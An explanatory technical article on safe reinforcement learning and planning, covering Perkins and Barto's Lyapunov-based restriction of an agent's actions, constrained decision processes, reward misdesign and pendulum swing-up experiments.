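# Restricting an agent's actions with control theory so that ordinary planning and learning stay safe

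## Agents, safety and the idea of limiting the available actions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action. One way to make an agent safe is to restrict its actions. Engineers work out beforehand which actions keep the system out of danger in each situation, and the agent then plans or learns as usual, choosing only from those actions. To work this out, they use control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer physical systems such as aircraft, chemical plants and robot arms. Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, first stated the idea fully in two papers. *Heuristic Search in Infinite State Spaces Guided by Lyapunov Analysis* (Perkins and Barto, 2001) applied it to planning, and *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002)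 applied it to learning by trial and error. Later researchers extended it to safety filters, components that check each action an agent proposes and change the unsafe ones.

### The decision process

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states, each describing everything about the system at one moment that affects what happens next. For a car, that includes its position and speed and those of the vehicles around it. In each state s, the agent chooses an action a from a set of allowed actions, A(s). The system then moves to a next state and the agent incurs a cost. Both may be random, but their probabilities depend only on s and a. In some problems, the trial ends when the system reaches a goal state.

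A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost,

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, can give later costs less weight. Many authors maximise rewards instead of minimising costs. A reward is simply a cost with its sign reversed.

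An agent can plan by search if it has a model of the process that it can use to compute which states may follow each action. It tries sequences of actions on the model, adds up the costs of each sequence and carries out the best one it finds. A*, a standard search algorithm, always extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost.

An agent uses reinforcement learning when it does not know the probabilities and costs in advance. It acts, observes what follows and shifts its policy towards the actions that turned out well. Some algorithms estimate how good each state or action is, some adjust the policy directly, and many do both. All of them need exploration, which means trying actions not currently thought best to learn about them, because an agent that always took the action with the best record might never find a better one. Under a simple rule that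 Perkins and Barto used in their robot-arm experiments, the agent takes a random action about one time in ten and the best-looking action otherwise.

### Danger during learning and after it

Exploration is harmless in a board game but can be dangerous when an agent controls machinery. When OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing learning agents, it gave the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble parts. Early in training, the arm may flail at random and hit people working nearby. A barrier would protect them, but it would not work for a system that has to operate among people.

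An agent can still be dangerous after it has become competent. As Perkins and Barto pointed out, exploratory actions can still degrade its performance, and with many algorithms a policy may get worse before it gets better. Developers avoid most of the harm by training in simulation, where a crash does no damage. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei nonetheless expected training to shift towards the real world, because some of its complexities, such as how people interact with AI systems, are hard to simulate.

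Once learning stops and the policy is fixed, exploration no longer causes trouble, but someone still has to show that the policy is safe in every state the system may reach. One of the simplest questions of this kind is whether a system that starts in a set T of safe states will stay in T for ever. If the system has finitely many states, a computer can in principle answer by following every possible transition. A robot, however, has infinitely many states, because angles and speeds vary continuously. For such systems the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Even quite simple systems with continuous states can imitate any computer program, so a general method for predicting whether they ever leave T could also predict whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

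Undecidability rules out a general method for proving that a policy is safe, but a proof may still exist for a particular policy. Control engineers have many such proofs for controllers that they designed with the proof in mind. A policy learned by trial and error is not designed that way.

### A smaller set of actions

Perkins and Barto left the learning algorithm unchanged and restricted A(s), the set of actions that the decision process allows in each state s. A designer can replace the full set with a smaller one, the safe action set, and let any algorithm choose within it. They treated the agent as a black box, so their guarantee has to hold however the agent chooses, whether it is learning, acting at random or following a policy that it learned long ago.

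The smaller set must exclude actions that make a later accident unavoidable, as well as those that cause one immediately. A car at full speed ten metres from a wall has not yet crashed, but every action still open to it ends in a crash. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022), a survey of methods, therefore places two conditions on an allowed action: every state that may follow must be safe, and every such state must have at least one allowed action. If the system starts in a safe state with an allowed action, any allowed action the agent takes leads to another safe state with an allowed action, so by induction the system stays safe. This argument does not depend on rewards, learning or the agent's reasons for choosing an action.

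Designers rarely know every safe action, so they limit the agent to those that a check can certify. The check may reject some harmless actions, but it must never pass a dangerous one. Perkins and Barto conceded that a restriction may therefore rule out satisfactory behaviours that would have performed better than any that remain. The check also requires a model of how the system responds to actions, which many reinforcement learning methods do not need.

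### Soft, probabilistic and hard guarantees

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of guarantee for safe learning methods. Let g(s, a, w) be a number that is positive exactly when the system breaks a safety constraint, where w is a disturbance, such as wind, that the agent does not choose. Under a hard guarantee, g(s, a, w) ≤ 0 at every step. Under a probabilistic guarantee, g(s, a, w) ≤ 0 with probability at least p. A soft guarantee only encourages the system to respect the constraint, through a penalty for exceeding it or a limit on the expected total of g over a whole run.

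The strength of a probabilistic guarantee depends heavily on the period that the probability covers. If a robot respects its constraint with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it never breaks the constraint over 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter form, in which the system must stay in the safe set from the first step to the last with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

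Restricting an agent's actions can give a hard guarantee of safety if the designer's model covers everything the system and its surroundings may do. If the model is statistical, the guarantee is probabilistic. Krasowski and colleagues reserve hard guarantees for uses where a single failure would be disastrous, such as autonomous driving and energy grids, and see soft methods as promising where unsafe actions cause no major damage.

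### Penalties, limits on expected cost, and checks after training

The simplest alternative to a restriction leaves every action available and subtracts a penalty from the reward when something goes wrong. The difficulty is to choose the size of the penalty. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. They compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher total. They then computed how rare crashes would have to be before driving scored better than staying parked. None of the nine required driving as safe as that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, by a rough estimate of such drivers' crash rate, and the strictest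 would have approved of a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, to which real-world standards do not apply.)

The obvious fix is a heavier penalty, but that can teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues think designers can avoid this, for instance with a better starting policy or a penalty that rises gradually to its true value. Even a well-chosen penalty, however, only discourages accidents without ruling them out. The agent can still take any action, and it learns how heavily accidents are penalized by having them.

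A constrained Markov decision process measures harm with a cost function separate from the reward and sets a limit d on the expected total cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that respect the limit. OpenAI illustrated how this differs from subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward, using a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the outset, reckless driving is profitable when trips pay well enough. With a constraint, the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

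This can make tuning much easier. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, gives an example from deep learning. None of 20 candidate penalty weights hit the target, but 15 of the same 20 values worked when used as the rate at which the constrained method adjusts its weight. A finer grid of values might well have included a suitable penalty weight. The paper also grants that a penalty is often the more natural choice for a quantity the designer is willing to trade against performance.

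For safety, the main weakness of the constrained approach is that the limit applies to an average. Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per trip. A policy that has one collision on ten trips in every hundred meets it exactly, and so does a policy that has ten collisions on one trip in every hundred, but the chance that a trip involves any collision is 10 per cent under the first and 1 per cent under the second. A suitable cost function can make a limit on the average imply a limit on the probability of failure, but Mestres and colleagues stress that the two are not equivalent. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) notes that the standard algorithms all constrain an expectation, and so they give soft guarantees. It also lists stronger variants, including one that satisfies the constraint with probability one by treating the remaining safety budget as part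 of the state.

Most constrained methods also guarantee little about the policies an agent tries during training. Mestres and colleagues at Caltech developed an algorithm that changes each learning update only as much as needed to keep the policy within the limit or steer it back. They proved that, if the initial policy is safe, any violation during training stays below a bound with high probability. The bound depends on the bias in the algorithm's estimates and on a sampling error that vanishes as the number of trial runs per update grows. They trained policies in simulation and ran them without further training on a humanoid robot and a small drone, although their practical implementation did not meet all the assumptions of the proof. The algorithm restricts the policy as a whole, and the agent may still take any single action.

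A designer can also let the agent train freely and check the finished policy before anyone uses it. The classic technique is model checking, in which a program builds a finite model of the system and searches all its reachable states to see whether a required property holds. If the property fails, the program returns a counterexample. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, cites a case from outside machine learning in which a model checker found an error in a system for protecting buildings against earthquakes. The error would have made the system worsen the vibrations it was meant to dampen. If the model is accurate, a successful check guarantees that the finished policy has the required property. It does not guarantee safety during training, and if the check fails, the designer still has to repair the policy.

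### Where the concern came from

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington raised the problem with planning researchers in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). They took the title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, and they called the paper a call to arms. In one of their examples, a software agent ordered to bring disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup.

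Their remedy was a type of constraint that overrides orders. In the disk example, every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape, and no action may make this false for a file if it was true at the start. Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If it finds a conflict, it can add a step that removes the conflict, such as copying the file to tape first, or reject the action and look for another. Safe planning therefore remains an ordinary planning problem. Rejecting actions may speed up the search by leaving fewer options, but it may also force the planner to search much deeper or without end. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world and that every action has a predictable effect. They listed relaxing these assumptions among the open problems.

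Diana Gordon, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, took up their call for agents that learn. Her agents follow plans in the form of finite-state automata (diagrams of states and permitted transitions) and adapt these plans by small random changes. In her running example, two planetary rovers pass samples to a lander. A model checker verifies the plans before the mission and again after every change, and a failed check leads to a repair or a different change. These checks can be too slow, because the time they take grows exponentially with the number of agents. Gordon proved that certain kinds of change can never break certain classes of property, so they need no new check. She devised partial checks for the other kinds, one of which ran up to half a billion times faster than a full check.

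Perkins and Barto knew this work and doubted that it would work for the continuous, infinite sets of states that interested them. Their own restriction needs no check while the agent runs, because the designer does the proof once, when choosing the actions. Manfred Huber and Roderic Grupen had already built learning robots in a similar way in the late 1990s, by removing from the start any actions that violate basic safety constraints. Perkins and Barto wanted a guarantee of success as well as safety. They obtained it by allowing only actions that reduce a Lyapunov function, a number that falls along every path of the system like energy lost to friction.

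## Lyapunov functions: making every allowed action lead towards the goal

A ball rolling across a level floor slows down because friction turns its energy of motion into heat. We can tell that it will stop without calculating its path, because its energy falls as long as it moves and cannot fall below zero. Aleksandr Lyapunov turned this kind of argument into a general method in the late nineteenth century. A Lyapunov function L gives each state of a system a number that falls along every path the system can take until the system settles. In a physical system, L may be real energy, as in Perkins and Barto's example of a mechanical wristwatch, which runs down as the energy in its spring drives the hands. L may also be a more abstract quantity, such as the error between the present state and a desired one.

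For a system with controls, unlike a rolling ball, engineers use a control Lyapunov function, which some available action can always decrease. Suppose a cart with a mass of one kilogram is moving at speed v, and L is its kinetic energy, ½v². A force u along the direction of travel changes L at the rate uv, so pushing the cart forwards raises L and braking lowers it as long as the cart is moving. A designer who wants the cart to stop can therefore allow only braking forces and let the agent choose among them, for instance to protect the cargo or reduce wear on the brake pads.

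Control theorists had known since at least 1960 that a system can usually decrease L in more than one way, and that a designer can choose among these ways to reduce costs. Perkins and Barto saw their contribution as applying this idea to learning systems.

The difficult part is finding L. Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto acknowledged in an earlier report on the same project, *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2000), that no general procedure exists for nonlinear systems. Procedures exist for linear systems and some classes of nonlinear ones, and engineers already know Lyapunov functions for many practical problems.

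### What a designer may want to prove

Perkins and Barto listed five properties a designer might want a system to have. Each concerns a set T of states, and s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the states at successive steps.

- Remain in T: if s₀ is in T, every later state is in T.
- Reach T: at least one state is in T.
- Reach and remain in T: from some step onwards, every state is in T.
- Infinite time in T: infinitely many of the states are in T.
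- Converge to T: the distance between the state and T shrinks towards zero.

Each property may hold for certain or with probability 1. If T contains every state outside the failure set (the states the system must never enter), "remain" expresses safety. If T is the set of goal states, "reach" expresses success. "Infinite time" suits systems that no controller can hold still, such as a pendulum balanced upright in gusty wind. This property can be very weak, because strong enough gusts will bring the pendulum upright now and then whatever the controller does. "Converge" does not imply "reach". For example, if the drag on a ball is proportional to its speed, the ball keeps slowing but never stops.

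Control engineers normally prove such properties for a system combined with one particular controller, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy and may never settle on one. Perkins and colleagues noted that Q-learning, a popular algorithm that estimates the long-run cost of each action in each state, can diverge when it has to approximate these estimates. This is why Perkins and Barto treated the agent as a black box. Their theorems cover every action in A(s), so they hold however the agent chooses among those actions, even if it follows a rule of thumb that seems to work instead of learning.

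### A limit on the time to the goal

Their first theorem applies when every allowed action makes progress. Let L be positive in every state outside T, and let Δ be a fixed positive number. Suppose that for every state s outside T, every action in A(s) and every next state s′ that may follow,

either s′ is in T, or L(s) − L(s′) ≥ Δ.

Then from any state s outside T, the system enters T within k = ⌈L(s)/Δ⌉ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

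To prove this, suppose that the system takes k steps without entering T. Each step lowers L by at least Δ, so L is at most L(s) − kΔ, which is zero or less because k is at least L(s)/Δ. But L is positive everywhere outside T, so the system must be in T, which contradicts the assumption.

If L(s) = 2 and Δ = 0.1, for example, the system arrives within 20 steps. The cart has L(s) = ½ × 2² = 2 if it starts at 2 metres per second. Let T contain all speeds below 0.1 metres per second, and let each action be a braking force of between 1 and 3 newtons, held for one second or until the cart enters T. Outside T, the brakes remove at least 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 joules per second, so Δ = 0.1. The theorem then gives a limit of 20 seconds, although even the gentlest braking brings the cart to T in 1.9 seconds. The limit is loose because the brakes remove energy most slowly when the cart is barely moving, and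 the theorem applies this lowest rate throughout.

The theorem needs a fixed Δ because L could otherwise keep falling without ever reaching the goal. If L starts at 2 and falls by ½, then ¼, then ⅛ and so on, it never drops below 1. The fixed Δ also means that T usually has to be a small region around the goal, because close to a single goal state L would have less than Δ left to fall.

The same condition can also keep the system safe. Until the system enters T, L never exceeds its starting value, so the system stays in the set {s : L(s) ≤ L(s₀)}. Whether this set is safe depends on what L measures. The cart's energy, for example, depends only on its speed. Under the gentlest braking, the cart travels almost two metres before it enters T, so it will hit a wall one metre ahead even though L falls the whole way. To get safety from the theorem, a designer has to choose an L that is higher at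 every failure state than at any possible starting state.

The theorem also does not cover what happens after the system reaches T. In a decision problem the trial may end there, but a real robot arm still has to stay where it is. "Reach and remain" therefore requires another controller that can hold the system in T.

### When progress depends on chance

A random disturbance can push a system the wrong way whatever the agent does, so it may be unrealistic to require every step to lower L. Perkins and Barto's second theorem requires only a chance of progress. An action is good if, with probability at least p, it either brings the system into T or lowers L by at least Δ. The theorem assumes that L never exceeds some number U outside T, and that at every step outside T the agent picks a good action with probability at least q, whatever has happened before. Under these assumptions, the system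 eventually reaches T with probability 1, and the probability that it is still outside T after k steps is below a bound that shrinks exponentially as k grows.

The proof divides time into blocks of n = ⌈U/Δ⌉ steps. Call a step a success if it brings the system into T or lowers L by at least Δ. Since L starts no higher than U, n successes in a row are enough to reach T, by the argument of the first theorem. Each step succeeds with probability at least pq, so a whole block succeeds with probability at least (pq)ⁿ. The system can be outside T after m blocks only if all of them have failed, so

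P(still outside T after mn steps) ≤ (1 − (pq)ⁿ)ᵐ,

and the right-hand side tends to zero as m grows.

Exponential decay can be extremely slow. Suppose pq = 0.1 and the system needs five descents. A block of five steps then succeeds with probability at least 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The upper bound on the probability of still being outside T falls to one half only after 69,315 blocks, or about 347,000 steps, which take four days at one decision per second.

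This figure is so high partly because the proof leaves out any run of five successes that begins in one block and ends in the next. With those runs included, the average wait for five successes in a row is about 111,000 steps. Most of the delay comes from the weak assumptions, which do not limit how far an unsuccessful step may raise L. The proof therefore has to allow for a system that goes all the way back to U after every failure. A real system will often need far fewer steps, but the theorem cannot establish this.

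Exploration can supply the probability q. If an agent takes a random action one time in ten, and half of its actions are good ones, then q is at least 0.05. The agent is therefore certain to reach the goal eventually while it explores, but once exploration is switched off it may settle on a policy that never gets there. For this reason, one of Perkins and Barto's pendulum agents had a guarantee during its learning trials but not its test trials.

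The second theorem provides no safety comparable to that of the first, because L may rise as high as U along the way. For further work, Perkins and Barto suggested requiring instead that the expected value of L at the next step be no higher than its present value. If every allowed action meets this condition and L is never negative, the probability that L ever reaches a level c is at most L(s₀)/c. For example, if a system starts at L = 2 and is in danger when L is 40 or more, the probability that it is ever in danger is at most 5 per cent.

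### Two ways to construct the actions

In Perkins and Barto's designs, each action is a controller, a formula that continually sets the motor torques based on the current state. The agent picks a controller, lets it run for a fixed time, such as one second, and then picks again. This gives a learning algorithm only a few actions to choose from, even when the motors can produce infinitely many torques.

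One way to build the menu is to design several controllers that each lower L by at least Δ every time they run, starting from any state outside T. The agent can then switch among them freely, because any sequence of them satisfies the first theorem. It only has to learn which switches save time or effort.

Alternatively, the designer can take almost any controller C and wrap it. This requires only one controller D that is known to descend. For a simulated robot arm, Perkins and Barto used the rule

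wrapped C(s) = C(s) if L(s) ≥ 0.1 and C(s) makes L fall at a rate of at least 0.1; otherwise D(s).

The wrapper applies this rule continually while the action runs, so D takes over as soon as C stops making enough progress. D also takes over whenever L is below 0.1, because L cannot keep falling at the required rate for long so close to the goal. C need not be designed to reach the goal. For example, two of the controllers that Perkins and Barto wrapped fold the arm up, away from its goal position, because a folded arm is easier to swing round. The wrapper lets the agent use the folding motion for as long as it lowers L.

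Perkins and colleagues had earlier described two looser designs, in which a descending controller takes over at randomly chosen steps and the agent controls the rest. In one design, the agent may do anything except raise L, and in the other it may do anything at all. Suppose again that the system needs five descents and that the descending controller takes over one step in ten on average. If the agent can never raise L, any five takeovers are enough, which takes 50 steps on average. If the agent can do anything, the five takeovers may have to come in a row, which takes an average of 111,000 steps in the worst case, as calculated above. An agent that always descends needs five steps. The ban on raising L also prevents a system that has come close to its target from drifting away again.

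*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) applies the wrapping idea to policies that neural networks have already learned. It combines a policy trained for high reward, which isn't guaranteed to reach the goal, with a fallback controller that is known to reach the goal and stay there, though perhaps slowly or wastefully. At each step, the program chooses between the two using a random draw and the critic, a network that estimates how much reward the trained policy will still collect. The method builds on an earlier one called Critic as a Lyapunov Function, in which the critic serves as L and has to meet a decrease constraint as the agent learns.

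Malaniya and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the combined system keeps the fallback controller's ability to reach the goal. In four simulated control tasks, the combined system reached the goal in every observed run. Their program needs no model of how the system responds to actions, whereas Perkins and Barto's wrapper needs one to check whether L is falling. However, the designer has to supply a fallback controller that can already reach the goal.

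### Staying safe and succeeding

A restriction that only forbids danger lets an agent do nothing forever, provided that doing nothing is safe. A parked car, for example, has the "remain" property. Rewards may encourage the agent to move, but an agent that has learned badly may still stand still. If the agent may only take actions that lower the Lyapunov function L, it cannot stand still anywhere outside the goal set T, so it has to make progress even if it has learned nothing.

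A system can also reach its goal without being safe, like the cart that slows down as planned but hits the wall. Malaniya and colleagues stress that their wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of safety constraints. They contrast it with shields and safety filters, which are mainly meant to prevent such violations and do not ensure that the system reaches a goal.

Many researchers now try to ensure both progress towards the goal and safety by combining a control Lyapunov function with a barrier function, which defines a set of states that the system must not leave. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes this combination as the most active part of the field since 2022. One of the open problems it lists is that the two requirements may be impossible to satisfy together when the model of the system is uncertain.

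The requirements of safety and progress can conflict even when the model is perfect. Suppose a robot's goal lies straight behind a wall and L is the straight-line distance to the goal. When the robot reaches the wall, it can lower L only by driving into the wall. A common remedy is to relax the Lyapunov condition when it conflicts with safety, but then progress is no longer guaranteed and the robot may stay at the wall forever. The conflict comes from the choice of L. If L measured distance along a clear path around the wall, the robot would always have a safe way to lower it.

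### Earlier robots that learned to combine controllers

Such functions were already in use in robotics when, in 1994, Singh, Barto and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, built a learning agent on them. The agent controlled a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal region as fast as possible without touching the walls. For each map, a program computed a harmonic function φ, which solves Laplace's equation,

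∂²φ/∂x² + ∂²φ/∂y² = 0.

The value of a harmonic function φ at any point is the average of its values on a small circle around that point. A local minimum in open space would be lower than this average, so φ has none there. A robot that always moves downhill on φ therefore cannot get stuck in a dead end, and φ's boundary values keep it away from obstacles and draw it to the goal.

Singh and colleagues used two such functions for each map, with different conditions at the walls. The agent's action was a number k between 0 and 1 that set the proportions in which to mix the robot's downhill movements on the two functions. Next to a wall, one movement points directly away from it and the other runs parallel to it, so no mixture of them points into the wall.

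Singh and colleagues compared this agent with an unrestricted one that chose the robot's accelerations directly, on a map of two rooms joined by a corridor. The mixing agent needed 100 trials to reach a level of performance that took the unrestricted agent more than 20,000. The unrestricted agent also crashed into the walls more than 200 times, although the paper gives no count for the mixing agent. The unrestricted agent eventually found a solution 6 per cent better than the mixing agent's. Singh and colleagues considered this difference acceptable in many problems.

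The safety argument is weaker than these results may suggest, because it applies only to a robot that can change direction instantly. The harmonic functions depend only on position, but the simulated robot had limited acceleration, so it could reach a wall too fast to turn away. Singh and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantee does not strictly hold for such a robot and claimed only a reduced risk.

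The argument that the robot always reaches its goal has gaps. If the two movements point in exactly opposite directions, some value of k makes them cancel out, and the robot stops. The paper suggests either having the algorithm check for this case or ignoring it as extremely unlikely. Perkins and Barto later raised the more general problem that a mixture of two Lyapunov functions need not keep the useful properties of either. The mixed movement always lowers at least one of the two functions, but not always the same one. If k varies from place to place, the robot may lower one function while raising the other, then do the reverse, and the argument does not rule out that it goes round in circles. Perkins and Barto avoided this problem by requiring every action to descend on the same L.

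In *Learning to Coordinate Controllers*, Huber and Grupen had a four-legged robot learn to turn round. As in Perkins and Barto's designs, the agent chose which ready-made controllers to activate instead of setting the motors directly. It described its situation only by the status of these controllers, for instance whether each had settled, which left far fewer states to learn about than a full description of the robot's joints would have. Because the designers imposed the safety constraints beforehand, the robot could learn while operating, in a single trial and without a teacher. The constraints protected it from basic errors such as unsafe combinations of controllers, but they did not guarantee that it would learn to turn.

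### Lyapunov functions for limits on expected cost

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticised earlier methods, including Perkins and Barto's, because people had to craft the Lyapunov functions by hand without clear guidelines. They proposed computing the function automatically, but they used it to enforce the limit d on expected total harm in a constrained Markov decision process. Their Lyapunov function tracks how much of this limit is left and does not require the system to approach a goal.

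Let h(s) be the harm that the agent incurs in state s. L must be zero at the end of the trial and at most d in the initial state s₀. A policy meets the Lyapunov condition if, in every other state s,

h(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s),

where the average is over the actions the policy may take and the states that may follow. In words, the harm incurred now plus the amount set aside for later must not exceed the amount available. Adding up this inequality over all the steps of a trial cancels every value of L except the first and the last. The expected total harm is therefore at most L(s₀), which is at most d. This turns a limit on the whole trial into a separate condition for each state, which an algorithm can check while it improves the policy.

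To construct L, Chow and colleagues need a baseline policy that already respects the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, and the baseline has an expected harm of 1 in a trial that lasts 40 steps on average. Spreading the unused 4 units evenly over those steps gives 0.1 per step. L(s) is the baseline's expected harm from state s onwards, plus 0.1 for each expected remaining step. In the initial state, this gives 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, which equals the limit. In each state, a new policy may exceed the baseline's expected use of the budget by up to 0.1. The algorithm looks for the best policy within this allowance, makes it the new baseline, computes a new L and repeats.

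Perkins and Barto's safe action sets either allow an action or forbid it, but an allowance of this kind can let the agent take a risky action some of the time. Suppose that in some state a risky action would use up 2 units more than the baseline's action. Under the rule of Chow and colleagues, the agent may take it with a probability of up to 5 per cent, since 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Because the rule limits the probabilities that make up the policy, the designer has to change the learning algorithm. Chow and colleagues changed the step that improves the policy in several standard algorithms.

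They proved that, with a known model and a finite number of states, if the algorithm starts with a policy within the limit, every later policy stays within it and performs at least as well as the one before. Their proof that the algorithm can reach the best policy requires the baseline to be close enough to it already, which is hard to verify without knowing the best policy.

They tested the method on a simulated grid of 625 squares, where a robot may drive through obstacles but incurs one unit of harm each time. "Safe" here means only that the robot drives through no more than a set number of obstacles on average. When the algorithm knew the model, its policies stayed within this limit regardless of the number of obstacles in the grid, whereas methods that adjust a penalty for harm began to break it as obstacles were added. In another experiment, agents using neural networks had to learn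 without a model. They started from random policies, so they had no guarantee at the outset, but once they had found a policy within the limit, their later policies also stayed within it.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extended the method to continuous actions, such as motor torques. One version of their algorithm corrects the policy's parameters after each update. Another adds a final layer to the policy's neural network to move each proposed action to the nearest one that satisfies the Lyapunov condition. They tested the algorithms in simulation and on a real robot navigating indoors. Because neural networks only approximate L, Chow and colleagues promised "near-constraint satisfaction" and added a rule that makes the next update reduce harm if a policy goes over the limit.

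Perkins and Barto's hand-made functions avoid this approximation error because the designer proves in advance that each allowed action lowers L. A learned function may be wrong in exactly the states where the agent relies on it. Kushwaha and Biron say the main open problem for Lyapunov methods in reinforcement learning is ensuring that a learned function remains valid despite approximation errors and in situations unlike those in the training data.

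## Experiments with a pendulum and a robot arm

Perkins and Barto tested their designs in ten simulated experiments, six with a pendulum and four with a robot arm. For each problem, they compared an agent restricted to Lyapunov-based actions with agents whose actions relied less on control theory. Singh and colleagues had already compared a restricted robot with an unrestricted one, but these experiments were the first broad test of the idea.

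All the agents learned with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that estimates the future cost of each action in each state. After each step, it moves its estimate for the last action towards the cost incurred plus its estimate for the next action. The parameter λ, here 0.8, controls how strongly each correction also changes the estimates for earlier steps. The agents stored their estimates in overlapping grids laid over the continuous states, so each experience also changed the estimates for similar states.

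Each experiment consisted of 25 independent runs, in which learning trials alternated with test trials. In learning trials, the agent took a random action one time in ten. In test trials, learning and exploration were off, so the results showed how well the current policy worked by itself.

### Pumping energy into a pendulum

The pendulum is a mass on a rod with a motor at the pivot. If θ is its angle from upright and u is the motor's torque, it moves according to

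θ̈ = sin θ + u,

in units that make its length, its mass and the strength of gravity all equal to 1. Each dot stands for a rate of change, so θ̇ is the speed of rotation and θ̈ the acceleration. The agent has to bring the pendulum from hanging at rest to upright and almost still, as fast as possible. However, the motor's torque cannot exceed 0.225, whereas gravity pulls on a horizontal pendulum with a torque of 1. The motor is too weak to hold the pendulum more than 13 degrees away from its hanging position, so the agent has to swing it back and forth, higher each time.

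The angle is a poor measure of progress here, because the pendulum moves away from upright on every backswing. Mechanical energy is a better one:

E = 1 + cos θ + ½θ̇².

The energy E is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. Since the model has no friction, a pendulum with an energy of exactly 2 coasts towards the upright position with the motor off. The agent therefore only has to raise E to 2, and L = 2 − E can serve as the Lyapunov function.

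The energy changes at the rate

dE/dt = −θ̇ sin θ + θ̇(sin θ + u) = uθ̇,

so it rises whenever the motor pushes in the direction of motion. Åström and Furuta (1996), in *Swinging Up a Pendulum by Energy Control*, had used the same principle for a pendulum on a moving pivot. At full torque, the motor adds 0.225 units of energy for every radian the pendulum travels. The pendulum therefore has to sweep through 2/0.225 ≈ 8.9 radians, or about 510 degrees, before it has enough energy to coast to the top.

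If a controller always pushes at full torque in the direction of motion, a slow pendulum might linger at angles where the push almost balances gravity and gain hardly any energy. Perkins and Barto therefore halved the torque near these angles when the pendulum was moving slowly. This keeps its acceleration away from zero, so its speed cannot stay close to zero for long. They proved that one second of this control adds at least a fixed amount of energy from any starting state, which is a condition of their first theorem. They built two versions, one using the motor's full torque and the other using half.

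### Four sets of actions

In Experiment 1, the agent could choose only between the two pumping controllers, for one second at a time. Experiment 2 added two constant torques, full power clockwise and full power anticlockwise. In Experiment 3, the agent could choose only between the constant torques. In these three experiments, the motor let the pendulum coast once its energy reached 2.

Experiment 4 used the least control knowledge. The agent had to steer the pendulum all the way into the small goal region around the upright position. This was extremely difficult with constant torques alone, so Perkins and Barto added a standard balancing controller that works only near the top.

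Each run had 20,000 learning trials. The table gives times in seconds, and trials timed out after 900.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Two pumping controllers | Two pumping controllers, two constant torques | Two constant torques | Two constant torques, balancing controller |
| Guarantee of reaching the goal | All trials | Learning trials only | None | None |
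| Success rate, first 10 test trials | 100% | 96.0% | 82.4% | 50.4% |
| Average time, first 10 test trials | 25.4 | 70.7 | 222 | 584 |
| Average time, last 1,000 learning trials | 21.2 | 21.0 | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| Average time, last 1,000 test trials | 21.0 | 19.8 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Longest learning trial | 34.6 | 80.9 | 171 | Timeout |
| Longest test trial | 35.2 | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |

The restricted agent performed well from the start. Its early average was 25.4 seconds, close to the 24.8 seconds that the full-torque pumping controller takes alone. The early averages in the other experiments appear to count each timeout as 900 seconds. If so, the 4 per cent of early test trials that failed in Experiment 2 contribute 36 seconds to its early average of 70.7 seconds, and the successful trials took about 36 seconds on average.

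Experiment 2 shows that offering an agent well-designed actions is not enough to ensure that it finishes every trial. The agent had both pumping controllers available, but some of its test trials still timed out. For example, it could choose the same constant torque at every step. A constant torque acts like a tilt in the direction of gravity, so a pendulum that starts from rest swings forever between the bottom and an angle of about 26 degrees. In learning trials, random actions broke up such loops, and none of those trials lasted longer than 81 seconds.

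Experiments 1 and 2 are not perfectly comparable, because the second agent also had twice as many actions to learn about. This may explain some of its slower start, but not how it could have a policy that never reached the goal, which was impossible for the restricted agent.

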